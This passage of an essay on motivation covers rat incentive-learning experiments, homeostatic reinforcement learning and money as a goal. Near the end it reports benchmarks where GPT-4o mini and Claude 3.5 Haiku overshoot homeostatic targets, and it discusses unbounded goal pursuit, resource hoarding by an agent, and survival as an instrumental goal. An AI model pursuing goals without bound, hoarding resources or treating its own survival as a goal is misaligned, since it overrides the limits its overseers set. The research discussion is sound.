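As Tolman would have predicted, rats that were no longer thirsty slowed down only if they had tasted the solution while not thirsty. The first three groups should have pressed about equally, but the third pressed much more than the first two. With eight rats in each group, this difference could be chance, but the third group's extra pressing accounts for much of the gap between the last group and the other three.

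A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing each rat with itself. Lopez and colleagues let 24 rats taste one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty. The rats then learned, while thirsty, to get one solution by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain, and by the end they did each about six times a minute. When they were no longer thirsty and neither action brought a drink, they put less effort into the action that used to bring the solution they had tasted while not thirsty. So they had learned which action brought which drink. The rats in the earlier experiments didn't know that the drink would be less good when they weren't thirsty.

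Later work has mostly supported these findings. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues repeated the result with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) extended it to mice. Recent reviews, including *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) and *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), still rely on the early experiments.

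One attempt to repeat the hunger-to-thirst result failed, apparently because the sugar water was too weak. Dickinson and Balleine also found that thirsty rats worked for very dilute sugar water straight away. They suggested that it tasted like plain water to the rats, which had drunk plain water while thirsty all their lives. If so, the rats had done their incentive learning before the experiment.

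### The lever and the food tray

To get food in these experiments, a rat presses a lever, then walks to a tray and pushes open a flap. Hunger affected the two steps differently, according to Dickinson and Balleine's account, which Byrnes quotes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry but opened the flap often.

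Byrnes imagines a full rat pressing the lever eagerly, setting off for the tray, losing its appetite on the way, and then noticing the lever again. People do something similar when they walk to the fridge after a large dinner and find they don't want anything in it.

Psychologists usually explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of learning. In *instrumental* learning, an animal learns what its actions cause, for example that pressing a lever produces food. In *Pavlovian* learning, it learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does. Psychologists treat going to a place where food appears as mainly a Pavlovian response. On this explanation, hunger directly affects responses to signs of food, but affects deliberate work for food only through experience.

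### When a cue for disgusting salt water becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, produced the most dramatic example of a bodily need acting directly. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rats got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever by nothing. Nothing the rats did to the levers changed what they got. They soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

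After at least 50 of these pairings, the team injected the rats with two drugs that make the brain respond as if the body were badly short of salt. The rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it, and within seconds they were sniffing, gripping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as they had before, so the drugs had not simply made them more active overall.

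Later that day, the rats got the salt water again and mostly reacted as if it tasted good. Five days after the test, when their salt levels were back to normal, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted water that salty since.

Past reward cannot explain this, because the lever had only ever led to something disgusting. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have learned what taste was coming, not just that it would be nasty. Their brains could then re-evaluate that taste when they needed salt. Earlier studies suggest the same. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that had tasted salt mixed into a bitter or sour liquid. When they later became short of salt, they sought out the bitter or sour flavour and drank it even with no salt in it.

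### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge uses the experiment to support a distinction he drew years earlier. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, divide reward into three parts. *Liking* is the pleasure that something gives. *Wanting*, or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward, or a cue for it, on an animal. The third part is learning, which provides the predictions. They put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. They measure liking in rats by facial and paw movements. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws at a pleasant taste, and gapes at a disgusting one.

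The salt experiment shows that an animal can want something it has no memory of liking. Wanting and liking changed together, though, so the experiment doesn't show that an animal can want something without liking it. In more than 80 percent of the rats, the salt lever itself set off the movements that go with a pleasant taste. Robinson and Berridge think wanting and liking can separate in addiction, where a person may crave a drug she knows will be unpleasant.

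Wanting in this sense also differs from everyday wanting. If the courier wants a sandwich, she does what she expects will get her one, whereas the animals chewed a lever that wasn't salty and had never produced salt when chewed.

The two kinds of effect also seem to depend differently on dopamine. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* (2011), gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and a cue for food no longer made them seek food more vigorously. But incentive learning proceeds normally under such drugs, according to Dayan and Berridge. The role of dopamine in salt appetite is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce rats' appetite for salt. That experiment measured the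 appetite itself, not the pull of a cue, so it doesn't refute Berridge's theory, but it suggests that an animal can be motivated to get salt without dopamine in that region.

### Byrnes's explanation of the two results

The rats in the salt experiment behaved as if they knew that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, while Balleine's rats behaved as if they didn't know that food is better when they are hungry. Byrnes thinks the brain contains this knowledge in both cases, but that in Balleine's experiments each of two parts holds only some of it and doesn't share it with the other.

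One part of the brain, which includes the cortex and the striatum, learns from experience and sends predictions to the hypothalamus and brainstem. The most important is a general prediction of how good a thought or plan is, a kind of learned value. Hundreds of others are narrower, for example that salt is about to reach the tongue or that nausea is coming. The hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly innate and get almost all their information about the future from these predictions.

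A bodily need can therefore change behaviour in two ways. The general prediction can change, but only if the animal has been in a similar state before and learned what was good in it. Or the narrow predictions can stay the same while the innate circuits respond to them differently. For example, a rat that is short of salt sees the lever and predicts a salty taste, as it did the day before, but an innate circuit now responds positively to that prediction, so the rat approaches the lever.

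Byrnes suggests that this second route didn't work in Balleine's experiments because the narrow predictions fade quickly when there is a delay or an extra step before the outcome. The salt went straight into the rat's mouth. A rat that presses a lever for food still has to walk to the tray, open the flap and start eating, so at the lever it barely predicts food in its mouth. It therefore relies on the general prediction, which reaches much further ahead but doesn't yet account for the rat's new state.

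The best illustration comes from Dickinson's own life. On holiday in Sicily, he ate some watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the watermelons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. Watermelon had attracted him from a distance because of what he had learned earlier, but being near it set off the prediction of nausea.

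### How well the explanation holds up

The results for the lever and the flap fit Byrnes's explanation, since the flap is closer to the food, but they fit the Pavlovian explanation equally well. A rat at the flap might also smell the food. Byrnes says that Balleine and his colleagues studied this more carefully in 1995. They found that incentive learning had little effect on an action that led to food almost at once, and a larger effect on an earlier action.

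Results that Dayan and Berridge review suggest that the number of steps between a cue and food matters even for Pavlovian cues. If a light predicts food and the food then loses its appeal, the light immediately loses its appeal too. A tone that predicts only the light is less affected. One possible explanation is that predictions of a particular outcome weaken with each step. Dayan and Berridge mention another, that the tone sets off a learned response directly, without any prediction of food.

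Salt might also be a special case. A serious lack of it can kill, so animals may have evolved a response to salt that they did not evolve for every food. An experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983 suggests that this is not the full explanation. In Byrnes's simplified description, rats had two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door while the plain-water door opened by itself, and for the others it was the other way round. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed the lever more, but neither group pressed it more than the other.

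If the rats had understood that they now needed salt and that the lever produced it, the first group should have pressed more. Byrnes thinks that simply being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and the lever was an obvious thing to interact with. So needing salt did not direct the rats to the particular action that used to produce it.

The weakest point in Byrnes's explanation is timing. In the salt experiment, the lever appeared eight seconds before the squirt came, and the rats went to the lever immediately. A rat could probably get from a lever to a food tray in less than eight seconds. Byrnes replies that the lever and sound are the same in the first second as in the eighth, so the rat responds throughout as if the salt were about to arrive. That is plausible, but it implies that the delay in seconds matters less than how similar the moment feels to the one just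 before the reward.

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues suggest a different explanation. A hungry rat does know that the new food is worth more, but is unsure because it has never been in this situation, so it keeps pressing at its habitual rate until it has tasted the food. Byrnes also considers a simpler explanation for the salt experiment. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then while eating faintly salty feed, and so have learned that salt is good in that state. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but the rats that worked for dilute sugar water show how easily animals can learn this kind of thing in ordinary life.

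Some evidence suggests that the salt response doesn't depend on sophisticated reasoning. Dayan and Berridge note that rats still respond to learned signs of salt when they need it, even after their neocortex has been surgically removed. This supports Byrnes's claim that the crucial circuit is innate and lies deeper in the brain, but it doesn't test his claim about distance. Researchers could test that by leaving a gap of several seconds between the lever's disappearance and the squirt of salt, which should make the lever less attractive to rats that need salt. They could also let rats press a lever that squirts a new food straight into their mouths. If Byrnes is right, those rats should press more as soon as they are hungry.

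### Does hunger teach by being unpleasant?

Incentive learning requires that food somehow registers as better when the animal is hungry. The food may taste better. Lopez and colleagues mention that hungry rats given sweet or starchy drinks make more of the movements that go with a pleasant taste. Another possibility is that eating relieves an unpleasant state, so animals learn to repeat whatever ended their hunger.

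Experimenters can compare these ideas by switching AgRP neurons on and off. In 2015, Nicholas Betley and his colleagues argued that the activity of these neurons is unpleasant and that animals learn to do whatever reduces it. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* likewise interprets mice's dislike of this activity to mean that the neurons carry the unpleasant feeling of hunger.

Hunger neurons quieten as soon as a hungry mouse detects food, so quieting them would not explain why the mouse goes on to eat. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) concludes that the motivation to eat must outlast the activity that caused it. The researchers switched on the neurons before the mice had any food, then switched them off and let the mice eat. A single session made the mice later overeat the food they had been given. The effect disappeared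 if the mice first ate as much of that food as they wanted, but not if they filled up on a different food.

These mice had learned something about a particular food, much as Balleine's rats did when they ate pellets while hungry. Relief can't easily explain this learning, because the neurons' activity had dropped before the first bite. *Obesity*, a 2021 review, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the neurons' effect may depend on whether food is available.

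The relief theory is better at explaining how animals learn to find food. When a mouse turns a corner and sees a pellet, the activity of its AgRP neurons drops suddenly just as its search succeeds, so the drop is well timed to help the mouse learn which corner led to food. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (2023) supports this, since briefly quieting the neurons helped mice learn about a particular setting. But a signal can improve memory without being pleasant, so this doesn't prove that the mice learned from relief.

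The activity before the drop may help too. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), researchers destroyed most AgRP neurons in newborn mice. As adults, the mice were worse at finding food in a maze and in a board with baited holes. They learned normally in a water maze and a fear test, which don't involve food. The researchers suggest that AgRP neurons strengthen connections in the brain areas they reach, which makes it easier to remember signs of food.

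The drop may also be a prediction of a meal, since it lasts only if the gut then signals that food has arrived. This is compatible with a role in teaching, because an animal can expect a meal at the moment its search succeeds.

The 2026 dopamine experiments by Bacharach and colleagues strengthen the case that hunger makes food more pleasant or attractive, because a larger dopamine response to food could make eating more rewarding even without bringing relief. Incentive learning would also explain why that response grew once the mice were familiar with the chocolate-flavoured pellets. However, mice are wary of new foods, so they may only have needed to learn that the pellets were safe. Artificially stimulating the neurons may also keep them active when the sight of food would normally quiet them.

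Animals probably learn from hunger in two ways. The unpleasantness of hunger, and the relief when food appears, may help them learn where to look for food. Hunger's effect on eating also helps them learn which foods are worth having.

### Desire, drive or emotion?

These experiments favour Butlin over Matthen, though not completely. If hunger alone gave an animal a reason to do whatever gets it food, Balleine's hungry rats should have pressed the lever harder even before they had eaten the food while hungry. Matthen could reply that hunger is a desire to eat, which the rats showed by continuing to open the flap. But a desire that makes rats keep opening the flap without making them press the lever harder is much more limited than the courier's desire to pay her rent, which can make her take an extra shift weeks in advance.

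Butlin's view also needs qualifying, because hunger and the need for salt affect some behaviour even when the animal hasn't learned what the reward is worth in that state. It seems best to call hunger a drive with two effects. It attracts an animal directly to food and to signals that food is about to arrive, and it changes how good the food is when the animal eats it. The animal remembers how good the food was and acquires desires for particular foods, which can then guide longer plans.

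People may need less direct experience than rats do. If the courier has only eaten at a noodle bar when she was full, she can still work out that the noodles would be better on an empty stomach, or a friend can tell her. But people don't always make the connection. Byrnes reports that his children get grumpy when they miss a meal, and are then amazed at their first bite by how much they wanted to eat.

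The experiments are weaker evidence on whether hunger is an emotion. Incentive learning isn't limited to appetites, since rats also need it to revalue something they have learned to avoid. In a 1979 experiment by Hendersen and Graham, rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. They went on avoiding it when the room was cold and the heat would have been welcome, and stopped sooner only if they had already felt the lamp in the cold. Hunger works partly through learned value, but fear may too, so this doesn't show that hunger isn't an emotion.

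*Animal emotion* describes a proposal that an animal's emotional response to a reward connects its Pavlovian responses with its deliberate actions. When a hungry rat tastes a new food, for example, it learns from its pleasure that the food is worth working for. On this view, the emotion is the pleasure of eating, and hunger is the drive that increases that pleasure. This distinction depends on counting pleasure at a taste as an emotion, which Panksepp, for one, did not.

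## How a bodily need becomes a reward and money becomes a goal

Babies don't want money, but most adults spend much of their lives earning it. Clark Hull, who thought that hunger simply makes animals work harder, tried to explain this by distinguishing primary drives, such as hunger and thirst, which are innate, from secondary drives, which people learn. On his theory, an animal repeats whatever reduces a drive, and things that regularly come just before the reduction become attractive too. In Hull's terms, the courier's hunger is a primary drive, and her learned goal of earning wages is a secondary one.

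Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s but later lost ground. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes three problems with it. A coin doesn't make anyone less hungry, so it isn't clear how reducing hunger could make coins attractive. Food injected into a vein reduces the need for food, but animals don't find it rewarding. Animals also act before they need anything, like a courier who eats a big breakfast to prepare for a long ride.

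Keramati and Gutkin try to repair the theory with ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. Theories of homeostasis describe what a body needs but not how an agent learns to meet those needs. Reinforcement learning explains how it learns but usually takes the reward as given, so they use homeostasis to define the reward.

### Reward as a fall in drive

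In one theory, each bodily variable has a target, and drive is the distance between the body's present state and its targets. The reward from a meal is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

For example, suppose an agent has only one need, energy, with a target of 100, and its drive is the square of the gap between its energy level and that target. At an energy level of 60 the gap is 40, so the drive is 1,600. A meal that adds 20 units lowers the drive to 400 and gives a reward of 1,200. The same meal gives a smaller reward when the agent is less hungry.

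| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Energy after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 95 | 25 | 115 | 225 | −200 |

At 90, the meal takes the agent from 10 units below the target to 10 units above it, so it ends up no closer. At 95, eating moves it farther from the target. Satiation therefore follows from having a target and needs no separate mechanism.

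The squared gap also makes the agent cautious. At 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 units gives a reward of 1,200. A gamble with equal chances of no food and a meal of 40 units provides the same amount of food on average, but its average reward is 800, because the second 20 units add less reward than the first.

Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula, in which needs can compete. For example, suppose the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the gaps. For an agent that lacks only energy, this gives the same numbers as before. But if the agent at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the meal's reward falls to about 614, because most of the remaining drive comes from thirst. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in animals, such as the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

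Digestion is slow, so an animal can't wait for its energy to rise before it learns that a food is good. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate how the food will affect its body, and that this estimate produces the reward. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. This idea also offers an answer to Matthen's objection that Schroeder's theory gets the timing of reward wrong. Eating can be rewarding at the first bite because the taste predicts a return to balance. Saccharin would be rewarding because its sweetness leads the animal to expect calories that aren't there.

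Taste is probably not the only source of reward, though. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

### Why seeking reward keeps the body near its target

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is a proof that an agent which maximises its long-run reward also keeps its body as close to target as it can. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its full amount, and a reward two steps away for 81 percent.

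The proof works by adding up the rewards along a route to the target. Each reward is a drop from one drive level to the next, so every level in between appears twice. It is subtracted as the end of one step and added back as the start of the next, where it counts for only 90 percent as much. A tenth of each level is therefore left over as a cost:

total discounted reward = starting drive − 0.1 × total discounted drive

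The agent can't change its starting drive, so the only way to get more reward is to have less drive along the way.

Suppose one agent starts at 60 and eats two meals in a row. It earns rewards of 1,200 and then 400, which counts as 360, for a total of 1,560. A second agent waits one step before eating the same meals. Its rewards count as only 1,080 and 324, for a total of 1,404, because it was hungry for longer.

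Without discounting, both agents would score 1,600, and so would one that starved for a year before eating. So an agent must discount if its reward is a *fall* in drive. Keramati and Gutkin go a little too far in taking this as an explanation of why animals discount the future. An agent that worked directly to keep its total drive low would have a reason to eat promptly even if it cared equally about every moment.

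The theory can also explain why animals prepare for a disturbance before it happens. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, their temperature dropped less and less. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm up in advance, which takes the body slightly off target at first but prevents a larger deviation later.

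One weakness of the original model is that the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its target can rest there forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the body drift by itself in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, and found that the main result still holds. A more serious limit, which Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge, is that the theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, so it doesn't yet explain why people enjoy company or new places.

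### A coin that buys the meal

Suppose that the agent has to pay for its meal. At an energy level of 60, it picks up a coin and then exchanges it for food. Picking up the coin leaves the drive at 1,600, so the agent earns no reward for it. But the food brings a reward of 1,200 one step later, so the agent learns to value the coin at 0.9 × 1,200, or 1,080. In Keramati and Gutkin's solution to Hull's problem with money, the coin doesn't have to reduce hunger, because it acquires learned value from the meal that does.

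Suppose the agent finds another coin when its energy is at 95. If it has stored a single value for coins, that value is still 1,080, and it will work as hard for the coin as before. A planner predicts that spending the coin now would buy a meal worth −200, which counts as −180 one step in advance, so it either ignores the coin or saves it for later.

Keramati and Gutkin's own learner is less easily misled because it tracks both its bodily state and its surroundings. It can learn one value for a coin when hungry and another when full, but it has to learn each from experience, much as Balleine's rats had to eat a food while hungry to learn its value in that state. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that predicts the outcome of each action and then calculates the reward from its current needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their theory to how the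 brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body.

Storing and planning differ most when coins can no longer buy anything. If the only shop closes for good, a planner that knows this stops wanting coins at once. An agent that relies on a stored value goes on wanting them until experience lowers its estimate. If each failed purchase lowers that estimate by a tenth, it falls from 1,080 to 972, then to about 875, and is still above 500 after seven failures.

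An agent that hoards its coins learns even more slowly, because it never tries to buy anything and so is never refused. In standard reinforcement learning, it estimates the value of holding a coin at each step partly from the value of holding it at the next step, which is nearly the same. With the same numbers, the coin's value falls by only 1 percent per step, compared with 10 percent per failed purchase.

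So an agent can keep pursuing an instrumental goal after it no longer serves its purpose, without ever deciding to want it for its own sake. But a stored value isn't quite a final goal, because it fades if nothing supports it. Stored value alone therefore can't explain a miser who loves money for forty years.

### How Byrnes gets from a bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes's account of motivation, which he revised in January 2026, also starts with innate reactions and ends with plans, but it doesn't need a target or a measure of distance from it. As an example, he describes eating a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, two years earlier and wanting another ever since.

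By the time he first tasted the cake, his cortex had spent years learning to predict what he would see, hear and feel, so it had a detailed model of the world that included cakes. Innate circuits in his brainstem responded to the taste with strong positive valence and reactions such as salivation. Other parts of his brain had predicted only a mild response, and the innate circuits corrected those predictions. From then on, the thought alone of eating the cake had positive valence.

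Byrnes explains how a desire becomes a plan with a pattern that people learn early in life. Idle thoughts about something good often lead to ideas for getting it, which sometimes lead to a workable plan, and a workable plan often leads to the thing itself. Each of these thoughts therefore has more valence than the one before. The brain tends to keep thoughts with high valence and replace those with low valence, so someone who daydreams about cake tends to end up calling the bakery.

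In an earlier version of Byrnes's account, a thought seemed better the more strongly it activated the idea of eating cake. A reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful should activate that idea more than looking up the nearest cash machine does, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes now says that the brain must have some signal that distinguishes plans from fantasies, but he doesn't know what it is. This leaves a gap in the account, which depends on the brain preferring workable plans.

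Byrnes also considers someone who feels sick while deciding whether to order a cake for next week. She knows she will enjoy it by then, but the idea of ordering it still slightly disgusts her, because innate circuits respond to the thought of eating according to how she feels now. She can order it anyway if the stored valence of the cake is strong enough, or if she likes to think of herself as a sensible person who plans ahead. People seem to combine stored valences with reactions to their present state.

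They also combine stored values with planning. In Byrnes's account, learning turns hunger into a desire such as wanting to eat at McDonald's, and planning turns that desire into walking to the bus. The planning can be flexible and clever, but the agent still relies on stored valence to judge which outcomes are good. It can therefore pursue an outdated goal intelligently. For example, if the thought of a full purse has acquired high valence, a miser can use everything he knows about people, prices and locks to fill it without considering what the money is for.

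### Chimpanzees with poker chips

Animals can learn to work for something like money. In the 1930s, the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave out grapes. They then pulled a weighted handle to earn chips, much as they did to earn grapes directly. When chips of one colour bought food and chips of another bought water, the chimpanzees usually chose the chips that bought what they lacked.

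We would expect a planner to choose as the chimpanzees did, but stored values could produce the same choices if the animals had learned separately what each chip was worth when they were hungry and when they were thirsty. Either way, the chips seem to have remained only a means of getting food and water, since animals generally stop working for tokens once the tokens no longer buy anything.

People can treat tokens in the same way. In the 1960s, Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin paid patients on a psychiatric ward in Illinois with tokens for doing jobs around the hospital. When the patients received the tokens whether they worked or not, most of the work stopped. Being paid repeatedly for the jobs hadn't made the patients want to do them for their own sake.

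In 1937, Gordon Allport argued that an adult's motives can grow out of older ones and then stop depending on them, as a tree grows from a seed but no longer needs it. He called this *functional autonomy*. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea, a good workman who takes care over his work though his income no longer depends on it, and a miser who keeps adding to a useless hoard.

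These familiar examples don't establish much about the mechanism. The sailor may miss his friends, and the workman may enjoy being good at something, so another motive could explain why each keeps his old goal. The miser's hoard may still be useful, since it could buy food or pay a doctor. To show that he wants money as a final goal, we would have to find out whether he would still want it if he were certain it could never buy anything.

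### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask why money motivates people so strongly when it has no biological use. One answer is that money is a tool that people want for what it gets them. The other is that money is like a drug, which imitates the effects of natural rewards without providing the benefits for which people evolved to seek those rewards.

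Lea and Webley argue that the tool theory can't explain everything people do with money, and the drug theory can explain some of the rest. They suggest that money exploits older instincts for trading and for playing with objects. When critics challenged their assumptions, Lea and Webley defended the view that money is both a tool and a drug.

Keramati and Gutkin use a similar idea to explain overeating. Food rich in fat, sugar or salt can be rewarding even to someone who has had enough, so they add to its reward a bonus that doesn't depend on need. In the earlier example, a bonus of 200 per meal would make the agent behave as if its target were 105 instead of 100. A meal at 95 would then be worth 0 instead of −200, so the agent would keep eating for longer than it should.

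We could extend this to money by assuming that each coin carries a small reward of its own, perhaps because collecting things is pleasant or because wealth brings status. This would explain the lifelong miser better than stored value does, since a coin that is rewarding in itself keeps its appeal even when it can't be spent. It would also make his love of money partly innate, like the fear of lorries.

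The three explanations predict different things when a currency becomes worthless. If money is only a tool, a person who plans well should lose interest in it immediately. If it has stored value, her interest should fade with experience. If money is like a drug, some of her interest should remain. People collect coins that no longer buy anything, which fits the drug explanation, but they may like old coins for reasons that have little to do with money.

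### Why hunger satiates and money mostly doesn't

Hunger has a target in the body, and eating past it is unpleasant, as with a third sandwich in a row. Money has no such target, so people can keep saving it without similar discomfort.

A planner that wants money only for food still has a reason to keep collecting it. Suppose its energy is at the target now but will fall to 60 every five steps, and it will buy one meal each time. The first coin will pay for a meal five steps from now, so it is worth 0.9⁵ × 1,200, or about 709. The second will pay for the next meal and is worth about 418, and the third about 247. Every coin adds value, but less than the one before. Economists call this pattern *diminishing returns*, and it differs from satiation, in which more eventually becomes worse.

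Money also meets more than one need. The courier can be full and still need money for rent, heating or her child's shoes, and she can't be sure how much she will need in future. An agent that relies on a single stored value has even less reason to stop collecting coins, because a coin's learned value doesn't fall as the pile grows. To value later coins less, the agent would have to track how many it has and learn that the hundredth makes less difference than the first.

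According to Yoshida and colleagues, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people set themselves financial goals, which then work like the targets of bodily needs. The courier's £600 for the rent seems to be such a goal.

Studies of taxi drivers have tested whether people stop working once they have earned a certain amount that day. In 1997, Colin Camerer and his colleagues reported that drivers in New York stopped earlier on days when they earned more per hour, as if they were working towards a daily target. But when Henry Farber later analysed several years of records covering all of the city's taxis, he found that drivers mostly worked longer when the pay was better. Daily targets may influence some drivers, but they don't seem to limit most people's interest in money.

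Exceeding a financial target also does no harm, unlike exceeding a bodily one. The agent in the example is as badly off at an energy level of 120 as at 80. The courier is no worse off with £620 than with £600, and she may start saving for a new bicycle.

### Bounded goals for AI systems

A common fear is that an AI system might pursue a goal without limit, like an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If a designer gave the system goals that, like hunger, have a target, it might stop when it had enough.

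In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024, last revised in November 2025), the independent researcher Pihlakas built a set of tests in which a simulated agent moves around a small grid containing food, water, gold and silver. Food and water are bounded goals, so the agent loses points for having too much as well as too little. Gold and silver are unbounded goals, so more is always better, though the tests can include diminishing returns. Pihlakas argues that final goals in biology are usually bounded, while instrumental goals such as making money are open-ended. The miser is an exception, because he wants money for its own sake.

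Pihlakas tested standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which trained for about a million steps, and the language model GPT-4o mini. For comparison, the tests included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The table gives average scores when the grid's layout kept changing.

| Test | Random agent | Best trained algorithm | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
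| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water with targets, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

When more food was always better, the best algorithm and GPT-4o mini collected it almost perfectly, though one of the other algorithms did no better than the random agent. When food had a target amount, all of them did about as badly as the random agent. Keeping the layout the same slightly raised the best trained score on this task, to −72.91. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible.

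These results show that giving an agent a bounded goal isn't enough to make it behave moderately. They are consistent with Keramati and Gutkin's proof, which describes the best possible behaviour but doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. The overall scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, so they aren't necessarily evidence of runaway eating. GPT-4o mini had only one trial on each test.

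In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found clearer cases of runaway behaviour. They removed the grid and asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose how much to consume at each of 100 steps. The models earned one point for each unit they consumed, but whenever they were more than ten units from the target, they lost ten points for each unit of distance from it. At every step, the models saw their rewards and all their past actions.

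Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two independent targets, they often did well for tens of steps and then let one quantity rise far above its target. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity under control but increased its consumption for the second by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 units in a single step. By then the second quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. The model earned 325 points for consumption in that step and lost about 110,000.

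The models also had trouble balancing two unbounded goals with diminishing returns. They could collect up to ten units per step and did best by dividing them between the goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out fairly balanced, but from the eleventh step on it put all ten units into the same goal. Telling the models that balance was beneficial reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

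GPT-4o mini lost hundreds of times more than it gained by behaving this way, so its behaviour differs from reward-seeking, for which there is separate evidence in language models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a tendency to fall back on maximising and a tendency to imitate its own earlier answers. The steady increases of five units fit imitation well, because they look like the continuation of a number sequence. Researchers could test this by hiding the history, which the models didn't need for the task.

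Each model had only ten runs per test, some of which went well throughout, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

Designers might want more than an agent that meets its targets perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes Harry Klopf's 1982 argument that homeostasis is too limiting to explain intelligence, because an agent that only corrects deviations has a definite end point, while one that maximises something can always look for improvements. Keramati and Gutkin's work weakens this argument somewhat, because their agents learn to prepare for the future even though their targets are fixed. But their theory doesn't cover curiosity, which is closer to what Klopf had in mind.

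A bounded goal also doesn't strictly limit what an agent does to achieve it. Suppose an agent is at its target on average, but chance events push it five units above or below at every step. Its drive is then 25 per step, and it could lower this by storing food, fencing off the store and keeping others away. For open-ended subgoals like these, Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns, so that each additional fence matters less than the last.

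The target still limits how much the agent can gain by preventing disturbances. With a discount factor of 0.9, removing every future disturbance would reduce its total discounted drive by 250, less than a sixth of its drive at a single moment of serious hunger. Whether the agent builds the fence depends on what building it would take and on the agent's other goals.

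## Fear of death as an emotion and survival as an instrumental goal

People use "wanting to survive" for three different motives, and the courier has all of them. When a lorry sounds its horn behind her, she flinches before she can think. Some nights she lies awake because she has remembered that one day she will not exist. She also wears a helmet because her child depends on her, a decision she made calmly in a shop. In this last case, staying alive is a means to something else, as money is at first, although survival seems too basic a goal to need learning.

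Flinching is an innate reaction to a sign of danger. Dreading death requires a concept of death, which people have to learn. Wearing a helmet to stay alive follows from a calculation that applies to almost anyone with plans, since a dead person can't carry them out. An agent could make that calculation without flinching or dreading anything.

### Protecting life without an idea of death

Animals can avoid dying without knowing what death is, because they have evolved reactions to particular signs of danger, such as the smell of a cat for a young rat. Many animals also avoid drops almost from birth. In 1960, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described their "visual cliff", a sheet of strong glass with a board across the middle, a patterned surface just beneath the glass on one side and a deep drop beneath it on the other. Newly hatched chicks and day-old goats would not step onto the glass above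 the drop. Of 27 human babies who crawled off the board, only three went out over the drop.

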